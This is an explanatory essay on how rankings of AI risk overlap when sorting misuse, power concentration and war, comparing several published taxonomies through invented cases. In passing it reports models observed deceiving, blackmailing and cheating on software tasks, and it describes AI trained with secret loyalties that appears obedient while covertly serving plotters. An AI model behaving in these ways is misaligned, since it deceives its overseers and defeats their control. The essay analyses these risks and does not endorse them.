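# How misuse, power concentration and war overlap in rankings of AI risk

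## What do misuse, power concentration and war mean when AI obeys its controllers?

Much of the writing on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) starts from the worry that a very capable system will pursue aims its makers never intended. Alignment is the work of preventing this. Other dangers can arise even when AI does what its controllers want. Somebody could use an obedient system to kill on a large scale (misuse), a small group could gain power that nobody else can check (power concentration), or states armed with AI could fight each other (war). Researchers, companies and international bodies publish lists of AI dangers, and some of them rank the entries by importance as if they were separate.

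### Obedient AI

Obedient AI reliably does what its controllers want, whether or not what they want is good. An AI with sound values of its own would instead refuse a bad order. In *Problems with instruction following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) calls instruction-following the de facto main target of alignment work. Herd's earlier essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), gives reasons to expect this: the people in charge of AI projects like power and prefer their own values to an average of humanity's, and instruction-following looks technically easier and leaves people room to correct mistakes.

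The definition doesn't specify who the controllers are. A company that trains a model and a customer who types requests into it both have some control over it, and a customer who tricks the model into ignoring the company's rules makes it obey the customer instead of the company. The clearest case is a person or group with its own copy of a model, which nobody else controls. This can happen when the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

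Nobody has built fully obedient AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists deception, blackmail and cheating on software tasks among the behaviors researchers have already seen in models. Assuming obedience isolates one part of the problem, and Amodei uses the assumption this way in a thought experiment. He imagines that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world around 2027. The obvious worry is what this new country wants. But if it simply "follows instructions", like a country of mercenaries, the worry is who gives the instructions. Terrorists could hire a few of the mercenaries, or a dictator or company could own all of them.

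An AI that obeys its controllers can still cause harm if one of them wants something harmful, or if two of them want incompatible things. Obedient AI also weakens some protections that exist only because large undertakings have always needed human help. Amodei points out that the people with the skill to make a biological weapon are seldom the people who want to make one, and that an AI tutor could teach the skill to those who do. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a similar point about rulers. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers who may refuse orders, but machines loyal to one person would not refuse.

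Better obedience makes things worse in one respect, because it removes a deterrent to coups. Forethought observes that a plotter is less likely to attempt a coup with visibly misaligned AI. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that the AI might turn on the plotter. A coup is still possible even if AI isn't obedient, since a would-be ruler might trust an AI that hides its disloyalty well, and then hold power only until the AI takes it.

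### Three dangers

**Misuse** is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause serious harm. For example, a few people who want to kill as many others as they can could have an AI system guide them through making a pathogen, find their mistakes and tell them how to fix them. They then release the pathogen and millions die. The AI has done what its users asked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) says in its definition of misuse that the system may work exactly as designed and that the risk comes from human intent. Authors differ on whether governments and AI developers count as misusers.

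The 1995 Tokyo subway attack, in which attackers released the nerve gas sarin and killed 14 people, is a partial precedent for the pathogen example. Amodei notes that a contagious agent was beyond the ability of such attackers, but reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested language models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He grants that a months-long project may demand more patience than most disturbed individuals have, but considers this flimsy protection because motive and ability need to coincide only once.

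**Power concentration** is a condition in which a small group holds vast power that nobody else can check, however the group got it. For example, a ruling circle might replace its soldiers, police and officials with obedient AI. Nobody could then remove it, because machines would do the work of anyone who went on strike and there would be no conscripts who might side with protesters. Even if the circle had not killed anyone, the situation would be dangerous because of what the circle would be free to do and how long its rule could last. The Khmer Rouge, with unchecked power, killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. AI systems might also keep carrying out a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death. 80,000 Hours is concerned with power concentration on a global scale, where a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future.

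A **power grab** is a deliberate, illegitimate act of taking control of a state or other major institution. It is one route to power concentration, but either can happen without the other. In 1967, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in a power grab that left power in the world about as widely spread as before. 80,000 Hours gives a fictional example of power concentrating without a power grab. A company called Apex AI supplies the advisers, forecasts and security systems that a government council relies on, and over several years its executives nudge one decision after another. They could seize the council outright but never need to, so no coup takes place. Great wealth can produce a similar result, and so can interfering with other people's ability to find out what is going on.

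*Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes both the risk of power imbalances and the opposite risk, that dangerous abilities reach too many people too quickly. Spreading AI widely is therefore not a simple solution to power imbalances.

**War** is organised armed fighting between two or more political groups, usually states. For example, two great powers could quarrel over an island, each with obedient AI that plans its operations and flies its drones. If one side strikes, the other retaliates and the fighting spreads to cities, millions could die even though every machine did what its commanders wanted. Herd describes a more extreme version, in which a growing number of people each control an AI that can improve itself, and whoever attacks first probably wins. In Herd's account, even one government's attempt to stop the others from building such systems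 could escalate to nuclear war.

### An act, a condition and a process

Misuse, power concentration and war are different kinds of things. Misuse is an act that someone commits at a particular time for some purpose. Power concentration is a condition, which can last a week or a century and may arise without anyone intending it. War is a process in which two or more parties respond to each other's moves until it ends. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) draws a related distinction between risks that come from a single agent and risks that come from several agents interacting, where the harm cannot be traced to any one of them. Chin puts chemical, biological and nuclear attacks in the single-agent class.

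A list of road dangers that ran "drunk driving, ice, pile-ups" would overlap in the same way. Each is a real danger that can occur without the others, but a drunk driver can also skid on ice and start a pile-up. It then makes little sense to ask which of the three killed the passengers.

The same can happen with AI. Suppose a president orders AI-controlled drones to bombard a city whose garrison has stayed loyal to parliament. The order is misuse, on any definition that includes governments, and it is also a power grab. The garrison and two provinces fight back for three months, which is a civil war. The president wins, and no force left in the country could end the president's rule, which is power concentration. If 300,000 people died, their deaths could be counted under three entries on a list of AI risks, so anyone who adds up the entries has to watch for double counting.

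The difference in kind also affects what a probability means. The chance of catastrophic misuse within five years is the chance that at least one such act occurs. For war, it is usually the chance that one breaks out. For power concentration, it could be the chance that the condition begins at any time during the five years or the chance that it still holds at the end, and these differ if some regimes fall quickly. If a questionnaire uses the same wording for all three, respondents answer slightly different questions about each.

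### What a risk ranking is

A list of categories sorts dangers so that readers can find and understand them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its contents list cyberattacks before loss of control, but the chapters are not ranked by the size of the risk. Overlap does little harm in a list like this. Grey and Segerie say they keep their categories because they help with explanation, even though the categories are not cleanly separable.

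A risk ranking puts dangers in order by some measure. The usual measures are probability, severity (how bad the outcome would be) and expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. Where a danger has several possible outcomes, one multiplies each outcome's harm by its probability and adds up the results. The choice of measure can change which danger comes first, as three invented dangers show:

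| Danger | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 million | 200,000 |
| B | 2% | 100 million | 2 million |
| C | 0.1% | 1 billion | 1 million |

A comes first by probability, C by severity and B by expected harm.

Not everybody accepts multiplying a catastrophe's probability by the number of people it would kill. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, discusses a safety panel that put the chance of a particle-physics experiment destroying the Earth at no more than 2 in 100 million. For one person, that is roughly a typical American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. Multiplied by the six billion people then alive, it gives 120 expected deaths. Because sensible people are normally averse to risk, Kent argues that running this risk is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. The panel's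 leader, Alvaro de Rujula, thought it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Rankings of AI catastrophes depend on the same multiplication, with far less certain probabilities.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranks 24 AI risks using a Delphi study of 272 experts, a survey in several rounds in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. They rated severity from 1 to 5, where 5 meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Two risks tied for first with a mean of 3.49: AI with dangerous capabilities, and competition between developers or states. But the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, compared with 16.6% for competition. Weapons and cyberattacks were also in the top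 five, as was power centralisation.

The top level of that scale could also mean "authoritarian lock-in", and Saeri and colleagues concede that this might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Anyone who ranks a pathogen against a regime that can't be removed has to decide how many deaths a loss of political freedom is worth, and reasonable people will give very different answers.

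The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) orders its responses by urgency as well as by consequences. It calls for quick containment of harms that are frequent and spread fast, and testing before release for harms that would be hard to reverse. It excludes military AI, so it does not rank war between AI-armed states. Amodei uses no numbers, but writes that people should worry about misuse for seizing power, likely "substantially more so" than about destruction by individuals and small groups.

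People rank risks because they cannot work on everything. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Donors also have to choose what to fund. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million. 80,000 Hours ranks problems for people choosing a career and scores each one on neglectedness and solvability as well as scale, so a smaller danger that few people work on can outrank a larger one. Regulators have limited attention too. Chin reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks, which do not include war or power concentration: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of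 control; and harmful manipulation.

Money or attention given to one of the three dangers may change the other two, because they are causally linked. A government or company that misuses AI may be seizing power by the same act. Fear that a rival will soon dominate through AI may lead a state to start a war. A catastrophic attack, or the expectation of one, may lead governments to concentrate control of AI. One danger can also reduce another. 80,000 Hours points out that if one country held all power, the risk of war between great powers would disappear, and that misuse of bioweapons would be much less likely if only one actor had the dangerous capabilities.

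## Where do published lists of AI risks put the same event?

Authors who fear the same events often file them under different headings. Running a few fixed events through several lists makes the differences easy to see. In these five invented cases the AI is obedient throughout:

- **(a) Pathogen.** A terrorist group uses AI to make a contagious pathogen and releases it.
- **(b) Cancelled election.** A head of state cancels an election and stays in office with the help of AI-run forces.
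- **(c) Conquest.** A state conquers a weaker neighbour with AI-controlled drones.
- **(d) Sabotage.** A state sabotages a rival's data centres, the rival retaliates and the conflict escalates.
- **(e) Lawful dominance.** A company comes to control most economic output without breaking any law.

The pathogen attack is misuse, and the cancelled election is a power grab. The conquest is a war that also concentrates power. The sabotage is a deliberate attack that starts a war, and the company's dominance is power concentration without a power grab.

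### Sorting by cause, remedy, actor or outcome

An early survey, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), sorts dangers by type of cause. It has four categories: malicious use (intentional), an AI race (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the AI). Sorting by cause makes sense if the aim is to remove the cause, and the survey follows each category with proposals, such as stricter biosecurity against malicious use, international coordination against a race and outside audits against accidents.

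Google DeepMind's researchers sort by remedy. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They distinguish four areas:

- misuse, where a user deliberately has the AI do harm;
- misalignment, where the AI knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend;
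- mistakes, where the AI does harm without realising it;
- structural risks, which arise when many people, organisations or AI systems interact.

The paper sorts risks mainly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. This is a practical way for a developer to divide up its work, because vetting users helps against a malicious person, whereas a malicious AI calls for better training and supervision. It also helps explain why the paper leaves out mistakes and structural risks. According to the paper, ordinary safety engineering can deal with most mistakes, and structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which are hard for a developer to supply.

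In a January 2026 essay, Amodei sorts risks partly by actor and partly by what the actor wants. His five headings are autonomy risks, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption and indirect effects. He arrives at them by asking what should worry a national security adviser when the imagined country of geniuses appears. Amodei argues that the actors most worth watching depend on the danger. Seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so the strongest actors are the most worrying. Destruction takes little strength if attacking is much easier than defending, and then the number of small actors matters more.

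The database described in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and held 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications by March 2025. Some of those classifications listed broad causes and others listed specific harms. No single scheme could cover both, so the team built two taxonomies. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm, into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Saeri and colleagues later asked experts to rank these 24 subdomains. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the AI is deployed.

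The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks into three categories by how the harm comes about. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* paraphrases them as intentional harm, systems that fail or operate outside their intended parameters, and broader harm from widespread deployment. Within each category, the headings are organised by subject, such as cyberattacks or labour market impacts. This suits a review of evidence because different researchers study pathogens and wages, using different methods.

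80,000 Hours sorts its list by the problem a person might work on, and includes problems outside AI. Catastrophic pandemics, great power war and extreme power concentration each have their own article. Separating them is useful to someone choosing a career, because a vaccine researcher and an arms control negotiator need different training.

The table puts each event under the heading that fits it best. Some placements are debatable, since none of the lists was written with these events in mind.

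| List | (a) Pathogen | (b) Cancelled election | (c) Conquest | (d) Sabotage | (e) Lawful dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Malicious use | AI race | AI race | Malicious use |
| Amodei | Misuse for destruction | Misuse for seizing power | Misuse for seizing power | No clear heading | Economic disruption |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misuse, unless the developer intended it | Misuse, unless the developer intended it | Misuse, structural risk or both | Structural risk |
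| Slattery and colleagues | Weapons and mass harm | Power centralisation, or weapons and mass harm | Weapons and mass harm | Cyberattacks, or competitive dynamics | Power centralisation |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use (biological and chemical) | No heading | No heading | Malicious use (cyberattacks), for the first strike only | No heading |
| 80,000 Hours | Catastrophic pandemics | Extreme power concentration, if the state is powerful enough | Great power war or extreme power concentration, if large enough | Great power war, if both are great powers | Extreme power concentration |

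### Terrorists, presidents and companies

The lists differ least on where to put the pathogen, which has an obvious culprit who wants to kill people. 80,000 Hours puts it under a different heading but doesn't really disagree, because vaccines and early detection work the same way whether or not an AI helped to make the pathogen.

Even the pathogen could be put in a different category if one considered earlier causes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company releases a bioengineering model to approved researchers, the model leaks, and an extremist group uses it to design a virus. They present this as malicious use, but their chapter on organisational risks includes leaks of AI systems among accidents.

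The cancelled election is harder to place. Hendrycks and colleagues put it in the same category as terrorism and call it "top-down" misuse, as opposed to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens. In both cases, somebody intends to use AI against other people's interests. But keeping AI in a few trusted hands, which hinders terrorists, makes those few more powerful. They recognise this and want a balance in who has access to AI and how much governments may watch their citizens. A funder who saw only the heading "malicious use" might still spend the whole budget on restricting access, which would increase the risk of top-down misuse.

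Amodei avoids this by giving destruction and seizing power separate headings. But some events fit one heading by their actor and the other by their purpose. Suppose a government that is about to fall releases a pathogen purely out of revenge. The purpose is destruction, but Amodei discusses governments under seizing power. In a note in the section on destruction, Amodei says that state actors are a worry too but leaves them to the section on seizing power, so the actor seems to determine the heading in this case.

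In the MIT repository, repressive governments appear in two domains. Slattery and colleagues put state surveillance used for "oppression and control" under malicious actors and misuse. Under socioeconomic harms, they write that centralised AI could enable governments to pursue overly aggressive censorship, oppression and surveillance. A coder will choose the first domain if the author stresses what the head of state does with the AI-run forces, and the second if the author stresses the missing checks on the head of state. The causal taxonomy doesn't separate the events either, because the pathogen, the cancelled election and the conquest would all get the codes human, intentional and post-deployment.

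The company's lawful dominance leads to an outcome much like the president's, by very different means. Hendrycks and colleagues treat entrenched corporate power as part of malicious use. They worry that companies with powerful AI could manipulate customers, gain unprecedented control over politics and drown out citizens' voices. This fits a company that sets out to manipulate people. But a company could also become dominant by making better and cheaper products, and it seems odd to call that malicious.

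Amodei puts the company under economic disruption. He distinguishes governments that disempower citizens by force from wealth so concentrated that a small group effectively controls policy. In the second case, ordinary people lose influence because the economy no longer needs their work. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP, a share that would be $600 billion today, and that the richest person at the time of writing already had about $700 billion.

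Amodei divides power concentration between two headings, seizing power and economic disruption. An AI company that manipulated its users to gain control would come under the first, and one that only became enormously rich would come under the second. Amodei wants limits on what governments may do with AI to address seizing power, and proposes progressive taxation to address economic disruption. To judge how much Amodei worries about power concentration overall, a reader would have to combine parts of both sections.

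80,000 Hours and the MIT team both sort these cases by outcome, so the president and the company can fall under the same heading. This grouping is reasonable for a reader who mainly fears that nobody will be able to check a small group. It is less useful for a legislator, who needs different laws to stop a coup and to restrain a monopoly.

### When the developer is the culprit

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI to take harmful actions "against the intent of the developer". The short label in their overview diagram omits that last condition. Both versions cover the terrorists, since no ordinary AI company wants its customers to start a pandemic, but only the short label covers the head of state if the developer supports the harmful action.

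If the government licenses its AI from a company that forbids using it against domestic opponents, the president's orders go against the developer's intent and count as misuse. If the company's executives support the president and adapt the system for this purpose, the same orders no longer meet the full definition of misuse. They also fall short of it if the government trained the AI itself, because the government is then the developer. The conquest by drones changes category in the same way, although the outcome is the same for the people living under the new regime.

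A developer's own power grab is the clearest case. If a company's leaders agree to use their AI to take over the state, this isn't misuse under the full definition, because they aren't acting against the developer's intent. It isn't misalignment, because the AI does what the developer wants, and it isn't a mistake, because the leaders intended the result. Shah and colleagues reserve the remaining area, structural risk, for harms that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. A takeover that depends on one determined chief executive would have been prevented by changing that person's behaviour, so it falls outside all four areas.

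An executive who plots without the board's knowledge is a partial exception. If "the developer" means the company as a whole, that executive is acting against its intent and counts as a misuser. Shah and colleagues recommend limiting how many people can access a model's weights on their own authority, which would make such a plot harder but would do little if the board were part of it.

This gap follows from sorting risks by remedy, and it is consistent with the paper's description of its areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Vetting, monitoring and refusal training are controls that a developer applies to other people, so they offer no protection from a developer who switches them off. The gap becomes a problem if someone else treats the four areas as a complete list of dangers. Amodei, who also runs an AI company, includes AI companies among the actors who might seize power.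 He ranks them fourth in severity, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and non-democratic countries with large data centres, in that order.

### War and dangers without a single culprit

The idea that some AI dangers have no single culprit owes much to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They argued that discussions of AI risk concentrated on misuse and accidents, and that both perspectives focus on the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system fails. They added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation and incentives of everyone involved. Dafoe also co-wrote the DeepMind paper, where structural risk is one of the four areas.

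Misuse, accident and structure were originally perspectives, so all three can apply to one event, such as the sabotage of the data centres. From the misuse perspective, a leader ordered an attack. From the accident perspective, an automated defence system might have misread a signal and struck back too hard. From the structural perspective, the question is why two governments had come to see waiting as more dangerous than fighting. These explanations are compatible, and a historian would probably want all three. An author who turns the perspectives into categories has to choose one for the event or put it in several.

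Shah and colleagues allow mixtures, but their test for structural risk is strict if taken literally, because it excludes any harm that a change in one person's behaviour would have prevented. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the captain and the political officer of a Soviet submarine both agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. If Arkhipov had agreed to the launch and a nuclear war had followed, the war would not have counted as a structural harm by the literal test, even though the torpedo was there because of the rivalry between the superpowers.

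A looser test is whether something else would probably have triggered the same event. The sabotage would be structural if almost any leader in that position would have ordered it, and misuse if it took an unusually reckless one. This seems closer to what people mean by a structural cause, but it is much harder to apply, because it depends on what other leaders would have done. The company's dominance is easier to judge, because a competitor would probably have taken its place if its chief executive had refused to expand. *Risk Areas*, an unsigned web summary of the DeepMind paper, lists a related example, the gradual loss of human control over political and economic decisions, under structural risks.

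Hendrycks and colleagues put war under the AI race because they think competition makes states build and automate weapons that all of them would prefer to do without. But the same chapter also covers deliberate attacks, such as a Russian military unit's hack of the Ukrainian power grid in 2015, which left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. The hack could equally have gone under malicious use as they describe it, because a state intentionally harmed civilians. Conquest could have gone there too. They argue that autonomous weapons make aggression easier because a leader can attack without risking soldiers' lives and so faces less opposition at home. A state might choose to invade for that reason even if nobody were racing.

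The heading "AI race" therefore covers both a competition and the wars it might lead to. States and companies are already competing over AI, so the chance of a race is close to 100%, while the chance that the race ends in a catastrophic war is much lower. A respondent who sees only the heading and is asked for a probability could reasonably give either answer.

Amodei has no heading for war. The conquest comes under seizing power, where Amodei worries that one country with far better AI could outwit all the others, like "a war between humans and mice". In a contest that unequal, the two sides would hardly be responding to each other's moves. Amodei also considers a world in which several powers have comparable AI, but focuses on the danger that each would repress its own population. That they might fight each other comes up mainly in a note on nuclear deterrence, which says that rival estimates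 of how well deterrence still works could destabilise nuclear conflict. The sabotage is close to this case and has no clear place among the five headings.

The choice of category affects how the dangers rank. Because Amodei's category of seizing power includes conquest, part of his greater worry about power seizure concerns events that 80,000 Hours or a military analyst might count as war. A reader could agree with Amodei about the likelihood and severity of every event and still rank war above power seizure by counting conquest as war.

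The headings of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cover the first strike on the data centres, as a cyberattack, but not the escalation or the conquest. They don't cover concentration of power either, although India's minister Ashwini Vaishnaw mentions it in a foreword as one of the wider impacts under review. The 2026 edition is deliberately limited to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and it leaves out topics from the 2025 edition such as bias, privacy and copyright. The missing headings don't mean that the writers consider escalation, conquest or concentration of power small dangers. Two members of the writing group, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, work at Forethought, which produced the report on AI-enabled coups.

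### One label for each risk

Slattery and colleagues state that many risks span more than one of the seven domains in their database, but they assign each risk to the single most relevant category. Their example is AI-generated disinformation, which could go under misinformation or malicious actors.

The sabotage of the data centres could go under any of three subdomains, depending on how the original author described it. If the author called it a cyberattack, it would probably go under cyberattacks and weapons. If the author called it the result of an arms race, it would probably go under competitive dynamics. If the author described AI systems on both sides reacting to each other, it might go under multi-agent risks. One reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where that seemed useful. The coders deliberately kept to each author's wording and tried not to interpret it, so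 two papers describing the same war could contribute to different subdomains without anybody having made an error.

Giving each risk one label has the advantage that the shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding. Cyberattacks and weapons account for 5% of the risks in the database, power centralisation for 4% and competitive dynamics for 1%. These figures show how often earlier authors listed something, but don't measure how likely or harmful it is. They also understate how often the subjects come up together, because a risk that is mainly about weapons but also involves a race counts towards the 5% and not the 1%.

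In the causal taxonomy, the coders instead marked a risk "Other" if it fitted more than one level, for example both intentional and unintentional, or if the source was unclear. As a result, 31% of the risks have "Other" for intent and 20% have it for the entity that causes the harm. Users can therefore see how many risks have no specific level, but in the domain taxonomy a risk that belongs equally to weapons and power centralisation looks the same as one that belongs only to weapons.

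## When is misuse of AI by a state or company also a power grab?

A head of state who uses AI-run forces to cancel an election is both misusing AI and grabbing power. Obedient AI could make this easier by replacing people who might refuse to help. But a state can also misuse AI without gaining power, and power can concentrate even if nobody misuses AI.

### Doing without other people's cooperation

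Suppose a president wants to jail 40,000 opposition activists before an election. Finding their addresses, drawing up the warrants, making the arrests and guarding the prisons might take 20,000 people. Some of them would refuse, warn the activists or lose the paperwork on purpose, and a president who expects this may never give the order.

If obedient AI can do all of this work, the president no longer has to worry about refusals. The mass arrests are misuse, and they are also a power grab if they keep the president in office after an election the opposition would have won.

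Rose Hadshar writes in her 80,000 Hours profile of power concentration that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Leaders have to convince a workforce of that size that what they are doing is good, or at least acceptable.

Coups have needed fewer people. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the other forces not to intervene, although mature democracies almost never have coups. A coup may therefore depend most on the cooperation of soldiers who stay in their barracks. Automating one brigade out of ten doesn't remove the need for that cooperation, because the soldiers in the other nine can still fight back. Plotters can do without it only if they control most of the country's forces or have AI that can beat the rest.

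A government can also lose the check that human officers provide by refusing orders, long before anybody misuses AI. It might automate its police to save money, lawfully and with voters' approval, and the next president could then misuse a force that never refuses. A rule against misuse would come too late to restore the check, so somebody would have to decide at the time of purchase whom the machines obey. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that they need too few "fingers on the button", and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive may have to help oversee them.

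### Amodei's four tools

Amodei lists four uses of AI that could create, entrench or expand an autocracy. The most obvious is fully autonomous weapons, which would replace soldiers and police. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each with its own AI, and a more powerful AI that coordinates them across the world. Such a swarm might defeat any army and could also follow every citizen.

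AI surveillance would do the work of informers and the officials who read their reports. Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, make sense of all the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. Opponents have to find each other before they can organise, and a government with such a list could arrest them first.

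AI propaganda would target the general population. An AI agent that had known somebody for years might be able to shape all of that person's opinions. Amodei's evidence is that today's chatbots already have a strong psychological influence on some users, who develop delusions or treat the chatbot as a girlfriend. These cases are far from showing that AI could make most people accept severe repression. 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear how powerful AI persuasion will be, because people may already be quite good at resisting manipulation.

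Finally, AI could give a ruler strategic advice. Amodei calls this a "virtual Bismarck", after the nineteenth-century German chancellor, and expects it to make the other tools more effective. It would weaken checks on power less directly than those tools, but it could replace human advisers, who sometimes object, resign or talk to journalists.

Owning these tools isn't misuse in itself. Amodei wants democracies to have strong AI for their defence, and he regards only domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate. He finds autonomous weapons and strategic advice harder to judge because a democracy under attack may need them. A drone army built to defend a country could also be used in a coup, so observers can't tell from a government's weapons whether it is about to seize power.

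Amodei ranks the actors who might seize power by their access to AI, existing political power and history of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already uses AI surveillance, including against the Uyghurs. Democracies with advanced AI have laws against turning the army and the intelligence services on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around these laws. Non-democratic countries with large data centres could seize the computers in them, though this wouldn't enable them to develop better models. AI companies have the expertise and many millions of users but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

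This ranking doesn't measure how likely each actor is to carry out a power grab. The Chinese Communist Party already governs China, so it doesn't need to seize power there. Amodei describes the danger as misuse for "wielding or seizing power", which includes a government using AI to keep its power or gain power over other countries.

### Gaining control of a military

80,000 Hours describes three ways in which somebody could gain control of enough military AI for a coup. One is a flawed command structure, in which a military might train its AI to be loyal to the head of state or another official instead of to the law. The people who wrote the requirements may only have wanted orders to travel quickly, but that official could now order a coup, and the misuse would begin with that order.

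Misuse can also become a power grab through a secret loyalty. A company's leaders, a foreign government or a faction in the army could train an AI that appears to do its official job but secretly serves them. If that AI helps to build later systems, it could pass the loyalty on until a military adopts one of them. The misuse would then begin when the plotters build in the loyalty, years before the coup. The generals would see the AI as disobedient, although it would be doing exactly what the plotters wanted.

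The remaining way is hacking. A country or company far ahead in cyber offence might take over many military AI systems at once. It might instead disable them, in which case a small loyal force could be enough to seize power.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also discuss loyalty to a leader and secret loyalties in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*. Another danger they describe is exclusive access, where a few people in a company or government keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan and carry out a takeover. 80,000 Hours considers an extreme version, in which the group uses superhuman strategy and persuasion to convince others to hand over power, or quickly builds a secret army. It calls this "even more sci-fi" than the other routes.

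80,000 Hours grants that these scenarios may sound far-fetched, and hopes that militaries will insist on safeguards before they rely on autonomous systems. But it argues that rivalry between great powers could rush militaries into using these systems, and that even rigorous tests might not find a secret loyalty. The need for safeguards is clearest when the command structure is flawed, because an official could then misuse a military AI just by giving an order it was trained to follow, with no new deception or further technical breakthrough.

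### Misuse that seizes nothing

In October 2026 OpenAI reported Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. Campaigns like these try to change what people believe, often in other countries, and a government can run one without taking over any institution. Calling every dishonest attempt to influence foreigners a power grab would put a forged newspaper article in the same category as a coup. But an influence campaign could be part of a power grab, for example if it helped install a president who took orders from abroad.

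Spying with AI can also be misuse without being a power grab. Amodei reports that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, including for state-sponsored espionage. A government that steals the design of a jet engine learns something valuable but doesn't gain control of the company it stole from. Some might not consider such a theft harmful enough to count as misuse. A clearer example is a government that has AI shut down a rival's hospitals in revenge for an insult. Thousands of patients might die, and the government would control no more than before.

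Companies can also do serious harm without taking power. A drug company might use AI to fabricate clinical trial results and then sell the drug for three years, killing 10,000 people. The executives would want money, and they would get it without gaining control of a regulator or any other institution.

Repression by an established government is harder to classify. The Chinese state's use of AI surveillance against the Uyghurs is not a power grab in the usual sense, because the state isn't taking control of an institution that somebody else ran. But the surveillance makes the state's power harder to resist, so it can add to power concentration. The claim that state misuse always concerns power is more plausible if it covers keeping power as well as seizing it, but the attack on the hospitals remains an exception.

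### Power concentration without misuse

Wealth can concentrate power lawfully. Amodei puts the value of all human labour at $60 trillion a year. Suppose a company's AI did a quarter of this work and charged a fifth of what people cost. Its yearly revenue would be

$$\$60\text{ trillion} \times 0.25 \times 0.20 = \$3\text{ trillion}.$$

Amodei thinks companies with revenues on this scale could be worth about $30 trillion and make some of their owners trillionaires many times over. They could end up controlling government policy even if all they had done was sell a good product at a low price.

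80,000 Hours explains why a government might stop serving its citizens in such an economy. Today even a selfish government has some reason to keep its citizens healthy and content, because healthy, content people work better, pay more taxes and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, this reason would largely disappear. Elections could continue, but they might have little effect because the world would change so fast between them, and lobbying and misinformation could weaken them further.

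Things might not go this way. Citizens would still have the vote, and 80,000 Hours also points out that people who have power today, including the electorate and the media, will try hard to keep it if they can tell what is going on. A legislature could tax the AI companies heavily while it still had the power to.

AI could make it harder for people to tell what is going on, with or without misuse. 80,000 Hours gives the example of AI advisers that subtly favour the company that made them. The company may have trained them to do so, or nobody may have thought about how the training would skew their advice. Citizens would get the same bad advice either way, but it would be misuse only if the company skewed it deliberately.

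The table applies the distinctions to these cases.

| Case | Misuse? | Power grab? | More concentrated power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence campaign | Yes | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Revenge attack on a rival's hospitals | Yes | No | No |
| Fabricated drug trial | Yes | No | No |
| AI surveillance of a minority by its own government | Yes | No | Yes |
| Election cancelled with AI-run forces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
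| Police automated lawfully to save money | No | No | Yes, if nobody else can stop an abusive order |
| Lawful wealth that gives control of policy | No | No | Yes |

### Who decides what counts as misuse?

The table is based on the assumption that people agree on what counts as misuse. They nearly always agree about a terrorist with a pathogen, but a government can change the rules that apply to it.

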